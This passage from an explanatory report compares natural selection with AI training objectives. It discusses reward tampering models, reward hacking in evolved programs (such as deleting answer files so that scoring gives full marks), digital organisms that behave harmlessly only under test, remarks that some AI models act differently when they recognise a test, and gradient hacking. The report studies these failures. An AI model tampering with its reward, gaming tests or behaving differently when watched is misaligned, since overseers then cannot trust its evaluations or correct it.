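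Neth argues that this condition is too weak because a lower limit on the omitted attributes can prevent the harm. In Neth's example, happiness and beauty are both valuable, but the proxy counts only happiness. Optimization ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is worse than starting with 3 units of each (6 in total) but better than starting with 2 of each (4 in total). Neth also argues that the condition is too strong because it excludes any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, though proxies obviously fail in such cases too.

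Neth proposes a replacement condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted feature is now above its minimum and that every feasible world where that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. If the condition holds, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. This seems a better account of why omissions are dangerous, and developers could at least debate whether it holds in a given case. The result still concerns only the long run, since Neth's model does not predict how soon the decline begins.

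The omitted-feature models count against any fixed criterion that leaves out things people value, including natural selection's, which nobody can falsify.

### Corrupted rewards and tampering

Other models deal with false records directly. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give every state of the world a true reward and an observed reward, and a corruption function turns the true reward into the observed one. They imagine a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that the observed reward there is 1, the maximum, whatever the true reward is.

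"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" first shows that no agent can be sure of doing well if any pattern of corruption is possible. Each possible world has a mirror world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r, but different corruption makes the reward readings identical. An agent cannot distinguish the two worlds, so a policy that earns high true reward in one earns low true reward in the other. For example, a robot that gets high readings from standing in the shower and from baking cakes cannot tell which reading is false. In the worst case, any policy's shortfall in true reward is at least half as large as that of the worst policy.

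That result is unsurprising, as the paper acknowledges, because unlimited corruption breaks every link between readings and truth. The next theorem is more troubling because it applies even when at most two states are corrupt, good states are common, and the robot can move freely and never gets stuck. An agent that maximizes its readings can still do almost as badly as possible, and so can one that treats its readings only as evidence about the true reward. With 100 risky states, either agent's average loss can reach 99% of the maximum reward. This happens because the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other evidence that could expose a false reading.

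In the model, the agent can overcome corrupt rewards by observing each state's reward from other states. If at most q states are corrupt and the agent can observe each state's reward from more than 2q states, a majority of the observations must be correct, so the agent can learn the true rewards in a finite expected time. One reliably safe observation point for each state is also enough. This approach suits sensor faults well but not a mistaken human judge, who may make the same error whichever state the agent observes from. The results also assume the worst case, whereas developers often know a good deal about where their evaluators go wrong.

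*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams with arrows from causes to effects to work out when an agent has a reason to tamper. An agent can gain by influencing something only if a chain of arrows runs from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. The paper distinguishes changing the reward function itself from changing the information that reaches it. Changing the information, for example by sticking a picture of a diamond to the camera, is closer to what this report earlier called misreporting.

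In one of the paper's small simulated worlds, an agent is supposed to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favors rocks. The agent can walk past a user, who corrects the mistake, or step on tiles that change the reward function. An ordinary agent uses the tiles to make both objects rewarding and collects them all. Other agents judge future events by their current reward function. One that considers how a correction would change its later behavior avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. One that ignores this effect neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, so the user corrects its reward function and it collects diamonds as intended.

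These conclusions hold only if the diagram is right, which requires, for instance, that nothing else in the world reacts to the agent's reward function. A diagram can rule out a reason to tamper but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that an influence is possible. Everitt and colleagues also leave open how to write a good reward function, so an agent with no reason to tamper may still exploit loopholes in the one it has.

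### Luck in an unfakeable count

Realized reproduction cannot be faked, but it is a very noisy guide to which genes are better. Suppose a mutation appears in one individual in a large population of constant size. Carriers leave 1.01 surviving offspring on average, and the others leave one. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, the standard assumption, a carrier has a 36.4% chance of leaving none, compared with 36.8% for anyone else, so the advantage hardly shows in a single generation.

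The mutation disappears for good only if every offspring's line dies out. The chance of that, q, therefore satisfies

q = e^(−1.01(1 − q)),

which gives q of about 0.98. A new mutation with a 1% advantage thus vanishes about 98% of the time, almost always while it is still rare. If the same mutation arose 50 separate times, there would still be a 37% chance of losing it every time.

In small populations, a harmful mutation can take over by luck. Among 20 organisms with one copy of each gene, a new mutation that has no effect on reproduction has a 5% chance of taking over. By the usual approximation, the chance is about 6% for a mutation with a 1% advantage and 4.1% for one with a 1% disadvantage. The harmful mutation is therefore about twice as likely to take over in this small population as a mutation with a 1% advantage is in a large one.

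Counting offspring does not identify causes either. If a useless gene sits beside a helpful one on a chromosome, offspring tend to inherit both, and the useless gene spreads too. Its covariance with offspring number is real, even though the gene does not increase that number.

The worked model shows that accuracy and resistance to faking are different properties. When one honest attempt is compared with one hack by real success, they tie 68% of the time, the honest attempt wins 28.5% of the time, and the hack wins 3.5% of the time. By test results, they tie 32% of the time, the hack wins 66.5% of the time, and the honest attempt wins 1.5% of the time. A single test result is therefore more likely than a single real outcome to separate the two, but it usually favors the hack.

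More attempts reduce the effect of luck on real outcomes, but they don't correct a biased test score. In 100 attempts of each kind, honest work will really succeed about 30 times, give or take 5, and the hack about 5 times, give or take 2, so luck is very unlikely to hide the difference. The test results will also differ clearly, but in favor of the hack, which will pass about 95 times, compared with about 30 for honest work. Averaging over more attempts therefore makes the biased score look more trustworthy. Evolution could average real outcomes over enormous populations and a very long time, whereas developers may have far fewer to learn from.

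## Evidence from living organisms

Animals can be fooled by other animals or by drugs that act on their brains. Those that are fooled usually leave fewer offspring, so selection works against being fooled, though often slowly. Some genes, by contrast, interfere with the making of eggs or sperm so that far more than half of a carrier's offspring inherit them. These genes can spread even when they make their carriers less fertile.

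### How selection limits false signals

In 1902, French colonial officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for dead rats, and later for rats' tails alone. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but rats without tails began to appear in the city, and some people bred rats for the bounty. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) uses the episode to introduce a scheme with four parts. A regulator (the colonial government) has a goal (fewer rats) and rewards or selects agents (the residents) according to a proxy (the number of tails). The scheme doesn't require a conscious mind, so it also applies to mate choice in peafowl. When a peahen chooses a mate by his tail, she is the regulator, healthy offspring are the goal, the peacocks are the agents and the tail is the proxy.

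According to John and colleagues, a proxy is liable to become less reliable whenever agents gain from a high score and can raise it without advancing the goal. For example, if some peacocks can grow an impressive tail with fewer resources than others, those peacocks will tend to leave more sons.

John and colleagues argue that selection acting on the regulator limits how far the proxy can drift from the goal. A company that pays its staff for the wrong thing can go bankrupt, and a peahen that chooses weak fathers has fewer surviving chicks. The failure can last if no such selection acts on the regulator, as in some public institutions.

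A peahen that chooses a poor mate therefore tends to pass her preferences on to fewer surviving offspring, much as a host bird that raises a cuckoo passes on its instincts to fewer. We need observations to determine how strong this limit is and how quickly it works.

### Drugs, sweeteners and contraception

John and colleagues treat dopamine, a chemical messenger, as one of the brain's proxies for value. Bursts of dopamine accompany unexpected rewards and help the brain strengthen the connections behind whatever led to the reward. The signal guides an animal well while it follows food, company and other useful things. Many addictive drugs interfere with the signal directly, so the brain strengthens the connections behind drug-taking as if the drug had been valuable. The brain also becomes less sensitive to dopamine, so the user needs larger doses and values other activities less.

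The regulator here is the circuitry that sets the animal's priorities, and the agents are patterns of brain activity that compete to guide behavior. These patterns can't plan. Taking the drug is an action that raises its own score, and an AI model that overwrites its reward produces much the same result. Nature therefore contains learning systems that can tamper with their own rewards. But a high dopamine level doesn't increase the number of children who survive, and an addict's neglect of health and family may well reduce it.

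Selection could in principle favor people who respond less to a particular drug. But this would take many generations, and chemists can introduce a new drug much sooner. John and colleagues list self-control, law and social pressure as people's defenses, all of which can work within a lifetime.

People sometimes fool their own senses on purpose. Sweetness is a proxy for energy in food, and the sweetener aspartame binds to the same receptors as sugar, with an effect about 200 times as strong. People who want a sweet drink without the calories choose it knowing that the taste is misleading. Similarly, sexual desire led to children until people had a reliable way to separate the two. Couples who use contraception do so knowingly, and they leave fewer copies of their genes.

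Natural selection can still act on people who use contraception, the standard example of humans getting around evolution. If inherited differences affect how many children people have when they can choose, selection favors the gene variants that lead to more children. No gene spreads by making people have fewer children, unless it helps their relatives have more.

Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) measured a change of roughly this kind in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*. They gave Icelanders a score based on many small genetic differences associated with longer education. People with higher scores tended to have fewer children and to have them later. Among about 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. At that rate it would take a thousand years to fall by one standard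 deviation. The score captures only part of the genetic influence on education, so the underlying change could be two or three times as fast. The study concerned births in general, not contraception, but even the faster rate would be very slow compared with contraception's effect on family life, which took only a few decades.

### Colors, weeds and embryos

In many bird and fish species, females prefer red, orange or yellow males. The colors often come from pigments called carotenoids, which many biologists regard as a reliable sign of health. But females can't always tell what creates the color, because some male fish make other pigments that may be easier to produce, and some male birds have tiny feather structures that make the color look stronger without extra pigment.

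The deception brings the male real offspring. Any harm falls on the female, whose young may be weaker than his color suggested, so selection should favor females that are harder to fool. John and colleagues give several reasons why it may not. One, from the biologist Ronald Fisher, is that if most peahens like long tails, a peahen that prefers short ones will have sons that few peahens choose. Another is that a poor signal can be worth using if a better one is too hard to check. Biologists still disagree about how reliable such signals are overall.

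When farmers pull up weeds, they tend to miss the ones that look most like the crop, so over many generations the weeds come to resemble it. Biologists call this Vavilovian mimicry, after the botanist Nikolai Vavilov. The weeds really do reproduce, but they do so because farmers can't reliably tell them from the crop. Natural selection does little to improve farmers' ability to spot them, because a farmer with a weedy field doesn't necessarily have fewer children. Farmers have to improve the test themselves, as developers do when a model finds a way around their evaluator.

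The contest may not end even when selection acts on both sides. A mother's body can abort weak embryos early in pregnancy, and in the ancestors of primates and horses, whether it did so depended partly on the level of luteinizing hormone. Embryos then evolved to produce a hormone that mimics it. Mothers' bodies came to require more of the signal and embryos to supply more, until the amounts became enormous. John and colleagues call this kind of escalation a proxy treadmill. They describe a simpler contest in marsupials, some of which bear more young than they have teats. An observer once counted 18 newborn opossums competing for 13 teats. Newborn marsupials have exceptionally strong forearms, which help a baby reach a teat before its rivals even if the rest of its body is less sound than theirs.

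### How quickly cuckoos' hosts respond

The best measurements of how fast a species corrects a harmful mistake come from studies of cuckoos and their hosts. A common cuckoo chick throws the host's eggs and young out of the nest.

In central Japan, cuckoos began laying in the nests of azure-winged magpies around the 1970s. *Brood Parasitism by the Cuckoo Cuculus canorus in Japan* (Nakamura, 1990) reports that cuckoos had used 79.6% of the nests in one local population. The magpies rejected no cuckoo eggs at first. *A Mathematical Model of the Evolution of Host Defensive Behavior* (Takasu, Kawasaki and colleagues, 1993) gives later rejection rates of 34.7% for a population with about 15 years of exposure and 41.7% for one with about 20. Not every population lasted long enough to adapt. *Dynamic relationships between the Common Cuckoo and a new host* (Nakamura, 1998) reports that magpies became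 less numerous after the cuckoos arrived and disappeared from one region.

Takasu and colleagues modeled the contest between cuckoos and their hosts with a single gene that makes a host reject cuckoo eggs. They assumed that rejection loses a pair 5% of its young. The outcome depends on how many nests a female cuckoo would use in a season while cuckoos are still rare. They also assumed that half of adult cuckoos survive each year and that an accepted egg has a 15% chance of becoming an adult, so each female must use at least 0.5/0.15, or 3.3, nests a year for cuckoos to persist. The rejection gene spreads only if the number exceeds about 4.1. Between 3.3 and 4.1, the hosts go on raising cuckoos indefinitely, because they lose fewer young to cuckoos than they would by rejecting eggs. At 11.2 nests, the value in the main simulation, about 60% of pairs eventually include at least one bird that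 rejects.

The rise in Japan may not be purely genetic, because birds can adjust their behavior. Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*, followed reed warblers in an English fen where cuckoos were declining. Cuckoos laid in 24% of nests in 1985 and 1% in 2012. When the researchers put model eggs in nests that looked unlike the warblers' own eggs, the birds rejected 31 of 42 in 1985–86, 32 of 126 in 1997 and 11 of 59 in 2012.

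Thorogood and Davies attribute the fall to flexible behavior. In the 1980s, warblers rejected 1 of 25 model eggs that closely matched their own, but 9 of 23 if they had first seen a model cuckoo at the nest. Selection probably favored this flexibility because the risk from cuckoos varies from year to year and over a few kilometers, and individual birds can adjust their behavior much faster than the gene pool can change.

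Other hosts have changed more slowly. Soler, Soler and colleagues (1994) found in *Micro-evolutionary change in host response to a brood parasite* that magpies of another species, in southern Spain, threw out great spotted cuckoos' eggs more often over time, by about half a percentage point a year. At that pace, going from no rejection to 50% would take a century. A defense can also persist after the threat is gone. *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes* compares red-billed leiothrix, a songbird, in their native range with those in a cuckoo-free place where people had introduced them. Both groups rejected almost every foreign egg on the first day.

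### Fair meiosis as a rule for counting

In all these examples, an individual that leaves more offspring also leaves more copies of its genes. That link depends on meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm. Most animals and plants have paired chromosomes, one from each parent, and pass on one of each pair to each offspring. If a mouse has two versions of a gene, each version normally goes into half of its eggs or sperm, so a mouse with 20 offspring passes on each version 10 times on average.

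In fair meiosis, each of a parent's two copies of a gene has a one-half chance of passing to each offspring. As long as this chance is the same for every gene, a gene can be passed on more often only if its carriers, including relatives who share it, leave more offspring.

Meiotic drive raises a gene's chance of being passed to each offspring above the usual 50%. Suppose a gene gets into 90% of a male's working sperm but reduces his offspring from 20 to 12. It leaves 10.8 copies on average, compared with 10 at the usual rate and 20 offspring, even though the male has 40% fewer offspring.

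In *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026) describe cases in plants, fungi, insects and mammals. They expect to find many more, because drive is easy to miss unless it affects something visible, such as the ratio of sons to daughters.

### Drive in mice

The t-haplotype is a block of genes that covers about a third of mouse chromosome 17. A male with one t chromosome and one ordinary chromosome makes equal numbers of sperm carrying each, as *Bypassing Mendel's First Law* explains, but the two kinds swim differently.

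Several genes in the block act early, before the developing sperm have separated completely, so their products can reach both t-bearing and ordinary sperm. These products disrupt the control of a protein called SMOK, which helps regulate the beating of the sperm's tail. Later, the t-bearing sperm make a special version of SMOK that partly restores normal swimming. This version stays largely inside the cells that make it, so ordinary sperm remain impaired. They beat vigorously but make little progress, so t-bearing sperm usually fertilize the egg. According to Presgraves and colleagues, 90% to 100% of such a male's offspring inherit the t-haplotype, while females pass it on to the usual half.

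Most versions of the block also carry a mutation that kills any embryo with two copies. We can work out how far such a driver will spread in a large population that mates at random. Let c be the share of adults that carry one copy (no adult has two), and let m be the share of a male carrier's working sperm that contain it. Then the driver is in c/2 of all eggs and mc of all sperm. An embryo inherits it from both parents, and dies, with probability

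(c/2) × mc = mc²/2.

An embryo inherits it from exactly one parent with probability

(c/2)(1 − mc) + mc(1 − c/2) = c(½ + m − mc).

Dividing by the share of embryos that survive gives the carriers' share of the next generation:

c′ = c(½ + m − mc) / (1 − mc²/2).

While the driver is rare, this multiplies its frequency by about ½ + m each generation, which is 1.4 when m is 0.9. Starting from 1% of adults, it reaches 20% in ten generations and about half in 16. The spread stops when c′ equals c, which requires

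½ + m − mc = 1 − mc²/2.

Rearranging gives (1 − c)² = 1/m − 1, and therefore

c = 1 − √(1/m − 1).

With m = 0.9, the square root is ⅓, so two thirds of adults carry the driver. Each carrier has one driving copy and one ordinary copy, so the driver makes up one third of all copies. The share of embryos that die is 0.9 × (⅔)² / 2, or 20%.

| Male carrier's sperm with the driver | Adults that carry it | Embryos that die |
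|---|---|---|
| 50% (fair meiosis) | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 18% | 1% |
| 75% | 42% | 7% |
| 90% | 67% | 20% |
| 99% | 90% | 40% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

If meiosis were fair, selection would remove this lethal gene almost entirely. Strong drive makes it common, and when drive is strongest, every adult carries the gene and half of all embryos die.

Experiments support one part of the calculation, the prediction that 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, of embryos die when both parents are carriers. In *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, such matings produced about four pups instead of seven. A normal number of embryos implanted, so the missing pups had died before birth.

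The model is much worse at predicting how common the driver is in the wild. Manser, Lindholm and colleagues (2011), in *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, note that the driver usually makes up only 5% to 15% of gene copies, whereas the model predicts about a third. They studied mice that lived in a barn near Zurich and could come and go freely. Over five and a half years and 2,177 pups, the driver's share fell from 24% of copies among the first adults to an estimated 4.5%.

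They attribute this to females often mating with more than one male. A carrier disables most of his ordinary sperm, which favors his other sperm but leaves him with about 56% as many working sperm as a rival. In four litters fathered by both a carrier and an ordinary male, the carrier sired only 19% of the pups, fewer than sperm numbers alone would predict.

Manser and colleagues ran simulations in which 30%, 60% or 95% of females mated twice. The simulations with the two higher percentages fitted the decline considerably better than the standard model did. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because four litters is a very small sample and nobody had measured how often the females in the barn mated with more than one male.

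### Drive in maize

Maize has a driver that works during female meiosis, which produces four cells in a row. Only the bottom cell becomes the egg. The driver is a variant chromosome called abnormal chromosome 10, or Ab10. It carries large blocks of repeated DNA, known as knobs, and genes for motor proteins that pull the knobs along the spindle, the fibers that separate chromosomes. *Mechanisms, Machinery, and Dynamics of Chromosome Segregation in Zea mays* (Duffy, Ngaw and colleagues, 2024) reports that the knobs move toward the ends of the spindle 38% faster than the normal attachment points do.

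Hall and Dawe (2017), in *Modeling the Evolution of Female Meiotic Drive in Maize*, explain why this advantage has a ceiling. Before meiosis, each chromosome consists of two identical strands. The normal and abnormal chromosomes often exchange segments, which leaves each with one knobbed strand and one plain strand. The first division separates the two chromosomes. In the second division the motor proteins pull the knobbed strands to the outer ends of the row, one of which becomes the egg. This pattern can occur in two thirds of cases. In the other third, both knobbed strands go to the same side in the first division, and Ab10 reaches the egg only half the time. The highest possible rate is therefore

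⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × ½ = ⅚, or 83%.

Measured rates are lower, between 62% and 79%. Drive does not occur in pollen, so a plant passes Ab10 to the usual half of its pollen.

If Ab10 gets into 75% of eggs and 50% of pollen, its frequency grows by a factor of 0.75 + 0.50 = 1.25 per generation while it is rare. It can therefore spread even if it reduces the survival of plants with one copy by almost 20%. In practice, it mostly harms plants with two copies, which make fewer seeds and less viable pollen. These plants become common only as Ab10 spreads, so it can enter a population without replacing the normal chromosome.

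Hall and Dawe tested many thousands of random combinations of drive strength and harm to the plants. When only plants with two copies of the driver were harmed, the driver always spread from rarity, and in about 98.5% of combinations it settled at an intermediate frequency. When each type of harm to those plants was below 10%, the driver took over the whole population in 83.5% of combinations. Once a driver has taken over completely, it loses its advantage because no rival chromosome remains, but it still harms the population.

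### Suppressor genes and recombination

A gene on another chromosome gains nothing from a driver's success but shares in the loss of embryos or fertility, so a mutation that restores fair meiosis can spread. Presgraves and colleagues describe such a suppressor in the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*. A driver on the X chromosome, called *Dox*, disrupts the development of sperm that carry a Y chromosome, so more than 80% of a male's offspring are daughters. The suppressor, *Nmy*, originated as a copy of *Dox*. It produces short RNA molecules that match the driver and silence it, which restores equal numbers of sons and daughters.

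Suppression can start an arms race, in which a driver evolves a way around the suppressor and the rest of the genome responds. However, suppression does not always evolve. The t-haplotype has probably existed for more than a million years, yet Presgraves and colleagues know of no established suppressor for it and cannot say why. Manser and colleagues suggest that mice may never have needed one because multiple mating already kept the driver rare.

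Recombination, the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes, is a more general defense. Many drivers need several genes that work together, and recombination can separate them. If an exchange leaves a chromosome with the poison but not the antidote, the poison disables the sperm that inherit that chromosome. Recombination also gives most genes new neighbors over the generations, so a group of genes can't easily stay together and spread at the expense of the rest.

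Some drivers have escaped this defense. The t-haplotype and Ab10 both contain inversions, stretches of DNA that have flipped and no longer exchange segments properly with the ordinary chromosome. An inversion keeps the poison and the antidote together, but it also makes harmful mutations harder to remove. *Complex History and Differentiation Patterns of the t-Haplotype, a Mouse Meiotic Driver* (Kelemen and Vicoso, 2017) found an excess of protein-altering mutations in the mouse driver. It also found large sections that ordinary DNA had replaced, possibly through rare exchanges despite the inversions. In maize, recombination helps the driver, since the 83% ceiling depends on exchanges between the knob and the chromosome's attachment point.

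### Whether a driving gene cheats

One reply is that the t-haplotype has not cheated, because it left more copies than its rival and all the copies are real. John and colleagues argue similarly that selfish genetic elements have "hacked" the organism's reproduction, which was only a proxy, by going straight to "the actual goal" of transmitting genetic information.

The reply is right about the copies, but it relies on counting genes, and the claim that nobody can game realized reproduction is usually about organisms as well. When meiosis is fair, a gene's spread tracks how many offspring its carriers have. A driver, however, becomes common in a way that reduces the number of offspring its carriers have. Drive is ordinary success if we count only genes, but that view is close to the objection that whatever spreads has succeeded by definition.

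Drive biases the copying itself, unlike overwriting a test score. Its nearest counterpart in AI would be gradient hacking, a mostly theoretical possibility in which a model, or part of one, influences the updates that gradient descent makes to it. The comparison is speculative. A circuit might persist because any change to it would raise the loss, and it might come to shield other features from change, without anything in the model planning this. A model with aims might also work out how training operates and behave so as to keep those aims, which is more like a cancer that evades the body's controls. Gradient descent has no equivalent of recombination to separate a circuit from the features it shields. It also doesn't make competing copies of circuits, so the mathematics of drive doesn't apply.

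The phrase "cannot be tampered with" is therefore true of the number of copies but not of the process that makes them. A gene can change how its carriers' reproduction turns into copies, and selection then favors it for doing so. In the standard model of the t-haplotype, for example, a fifth of all embryos die even though every copy is genuine. Other genes may reverse such a change if a suitable mutation arises and the species survives long enough.

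## Experiments with evolving computer programs

Programmers can choose what selection acts on, which biologists cannot do with wild mice or cuckoos. Programs that copy themselves with occasional errors evolve much as bacteria do. With an explicit fitness function, researchers define a score and their software copies the programs that score highest, as a breeder might pick the fastest horses. With implicit selection, programs compete for memory or processor time without being scored, and those that copy themselves spread.

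These experiments help because the optimizer stays the same while the feedback changes. Natural evolution and gradient descent differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. If evolution also exploits written scores, the problem is the scores and not gradient descent. Similarly, in the earlier model, one update rule had opposite effects on tests and on real success.

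### Exploits of written scores

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains many of the best-known cases, gathered from researchers' first-hand accounts of evolving programs that had surprised them. In one case, from 1994, Karl Sims was evolving simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that moved their joints. He scored each creature on land by its average speed over ten simulated seconds and hoped to see limbs or snake-like movement. Instead he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some somersaulting to keep going. Falling is a fast way to move, so the measurement was correct, but the creatures had found a loophole. Sims closed it by letting each creature settle before he began to reward movement.

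GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to the code and scoring each changed program by the number of tests it passes. Researchers tried it on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers in a set of text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly scored perfectly although they were plainly broken. One of them had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks when the files were missing. This tampering arose from random code changes and selection, without a language model or gradient descent.

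The deletion also gave every other program a perfect score, so the program responsible gained no advantage. In the Price equation, the covariance between score and any trait is zero when all scores are equal, so selection stops. The training method that subtracts the average reward would also stall, because every attempt's reward would be zero after the subtraction.

The collection includes many other exploits, some of which involve faults in the simulation.

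| Task | What the score rewarded | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Jump high | The greatest height of the creature's center of gravity | A tall tower that stood still |
| Jump high, second version | The greatest height of the block that started lowest | A long pole with a heavy top, which fell over and swung its foot into the air |
| Repair a program without using much processor time | Passing tests within a limit on processor time | Programs that slept forever, which used no processor time |
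| Learn which objects are poisonous | Eating food and avoiding poison | Networks that ate every second object, because food and poison always alternated |
| Stop a landing aircraft gently | Low force on the aircraft and pilot | A force so large that the simulator's number overflowed and sometimes read as zero |

The researcher Peter Krcah wrote both jumping scores, the second to close the loophole in the first. Some creatures that exploited the second score appeared to jump almost ten times as high as before, and he didn't understand why until he watched them move.

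Even winning a game can be a poor measure of what a program's makers want. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row contest on an unlimited board. One program had evolved to open with a move extremely far from the center. Its opponents expanded their record of the board to include that move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. Byrnes called winning a complete description of what AlphaZero's makers wanted, which is true only if they don't mind how the opponent loses.

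Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising anecdotes and published 32 selected from 90 submissions, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. Experiments that went as planned are missing, so the anecdotes show that evolution can exploit a written score in many ways, but not how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues think a gap between the intended goal and the score is probably the most common source of surprise in their field, a judgment based on experience rather than a count.

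### Organisms that stopped copying during a test

One anecdote in the collection combines both kinds of feedback. In the Avida system, small programs copy themselves, and those that perform certain computing tasks run faster and so copy faster. Charles Ofria wanted to study how these programs evolve to withstand harmful mutations. To study that on its own, he had to stop them from getting better at copying. He set the system to pause at every mutation, measure how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment, and delete it if it was faster than its parent.

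Replication rates stayed constant at first and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. They had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they looked harmless in the test but replicated quickly outside it. This is misreporting, although the organisms could not have intended to deceive anyone. Some current AI models also behave differently when they recognize a test.

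Ofria then drew the test inputs at random, from the same distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because the organisms began to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. Suppose a task makes copying 20% faster. A mutant that always performs it will always fail the test, but one that performs it half the time has a 50% chance of passing, and its descendants will then copy about 10% faster on average. The system tested only new mutants, so it would not test these descendants again unless they mutated. After 25 generations, a 10% advantage increases their numbers relative to the rest of the population about elevenfold, so one mutant that passes can make up for many that fail.

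The remedy that finally worked was to track replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and eliminate any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

The new method was still a measurement. Software computed a rate, compared it with another and deleted organisms based on the result, and a bug in that software might have been as easy to exploit as the missing answer files. But the new method used better evidence. The isolated test used a sample of behavior to predict how fast an organism would spread, and an organism could behave differently outside the test. The new method counted the copying by which the organism was actually spreading, so an organism that slowed down for the count also spread more slowly.

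Ofria wanted to control replication, which is easy to count, and he could observe every birth in his world. AI developers often lack these advantages. A developer who wants honest answers or safe software has nothing as direct to count.

The organisms that spread in Avida really did leave more copies, so they weren't gaming natural selection. But selection for real copies produced the misreporting, because organisms that fooled Ofria's test outbred those that didn't. Feedback that can't be faked may therefore favor deceiving any other evaluator that could prevent success.

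### Worlds without a written score

Thomas Ray's Tierra, developed in 1990, has no fitness function. As Ray explains in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, he began each run by putting one self-copying program of 80 instructions into a block of memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. The system gives each program a short turn on the processor. When memory is 80% full, the system starts deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that make the most errors. Random changes to the code serve as mutations.

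A program in Tierra can't write over another program's memory, but it can read and run the other's code. One small mutation changed a marker in the ancestor's code, so the program wrongly measured its own length as 45 instructions and produced a shortened offspring without the copying routine. The offspring could not reproduce alone, but it could copy itself by running a neighbor's copying routine. Ray called these programs parasites.

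Then 79-instruction programs appeared that resisted the parasites, and later a 51-instruction parasite overcame their resistance. Other programs, called hyper-parasites, took over a parasite's processor and used it to copy their own code. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction and evolved into cooperative forms that could reproduce only next to similar programs. Finally, 27-instruction cheaters appeared between the cooperators and captured the processor as it passed from one to the next.

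The parasites and cheaters exploited other programs, as cuckoos exploit their hosts, but they didn't game selection. They also didn't defeat Ray's purpose, because he wanted a diverse community, which he had expected to take years of tinkering. If he had wanted programs that could copy themselves unaided, the same parasites would have counted as a failure.

Ray still strongly influenced what evolved. If every program gets an equal turn on the processor, small programs have the advantage because they need fewer steps to copy themselves. When Ray gave larger programs disproportionately longer turns, programs grew, in one run to more than 23,000 instructions. The deletion rule also contains something like a score. A program moves closer to deletion when it makes an error and further away when it successfully carries out either of two difficult instructions. In principle, a program could delay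 its deletion by carrying out those instructions even when they served no other purpose. "No written score" therefore means that nobody scored the programs on a goal, although Ray did write the rules for running and deleting them.

David Ackley and Michael Littman created a world in the early 1990s in which the agents also learned during their lives. Each agent inherited two small neural networks. An action network chose its moves and changed as the agent learned. An evaluation network rated the agent's situation, and its weights stayed fixed for life. The agent's reward for a move was the change in that rating:

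r(t) = E(t) − E(t − 1),

where E(t) is the rating at time t. If a move raised the rating from 0.4 to 0.7, the reward was 0.3, and learning made the move more likely in similar situations.

The agents therefore carried their own evaluators, which nobody had written. Ackley and Littman set the general rules, but each birth and death depended on whether an agent found food and avoided carnivores. An agent whose evaluation network gave high ratings to places near carnivores would learn to approach them. It would collect plenty of reward until a carnivore ate it, but it would probably leave few offspring, so its evaluation network would become rarer. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) describes a later, ecosystem-like simulation in which the reward functions changed as the agents learned. The population gave up a harmful behavior that its rewards had at first encouraged,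 without intervention from the researchers.

But many things can go wrong in such worlds without any gaming. Ackley and Littman had published few of their settings and no statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the world for *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They ran 4,000 trials with each kind of agent and recorded how long each population lasted, up to a limit of 2,000 steps. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted 1,075 steps on average, and those that only learned lasted 1,015. Those that only evolved lasted 837, slightly less than the 864 for agents that wandered at random. Even with both evolution and learning, 88% of populations died out before the limit.

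Nothing could fake survival in those trials, yet selection alone did worse than chance. The most likely reason is that 2,000 steps was too little time for it to improve networks that began with random weights. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of rules, results improved, and populations that evolved and learned lasted 1,277 steps.

Changes that help individuals can also harm a population. According to Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*, Ackley noticed that his longest-lived creatures were ignoring some resources, so he edited their genes to make them use these. The edited creatures did better as individuals than any before them, but their populations were always smaller, and Ackley doubted that they would last more than 300 generations. Kelly gives no figures for the population sizes, so this is an anecdote too.

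Selection also favors traits that help immediately, even if they do harm later. Lehman and colleagues report that when researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rate, the organisms evolved to stop mutating altogether. Most mutations are harmful, so this was an advantage at first, but it prevented the population from adapting later. Chance causes further losses in small populations. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* describes simulated worlds in which useful behaviors appeared and then vanished, because of early accidents or the spread of mutations that were harmful in the long run. Larger worlds were more stable.

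### Language models that evolve code

The systems described so far used random mutations. Some later systems use a language model to propose changes and a written score to select which ones to keep. A language model can read the code, the error messages and sometimes the evaluator, so it may find an exploit in far fewer attempts than random mutation would.

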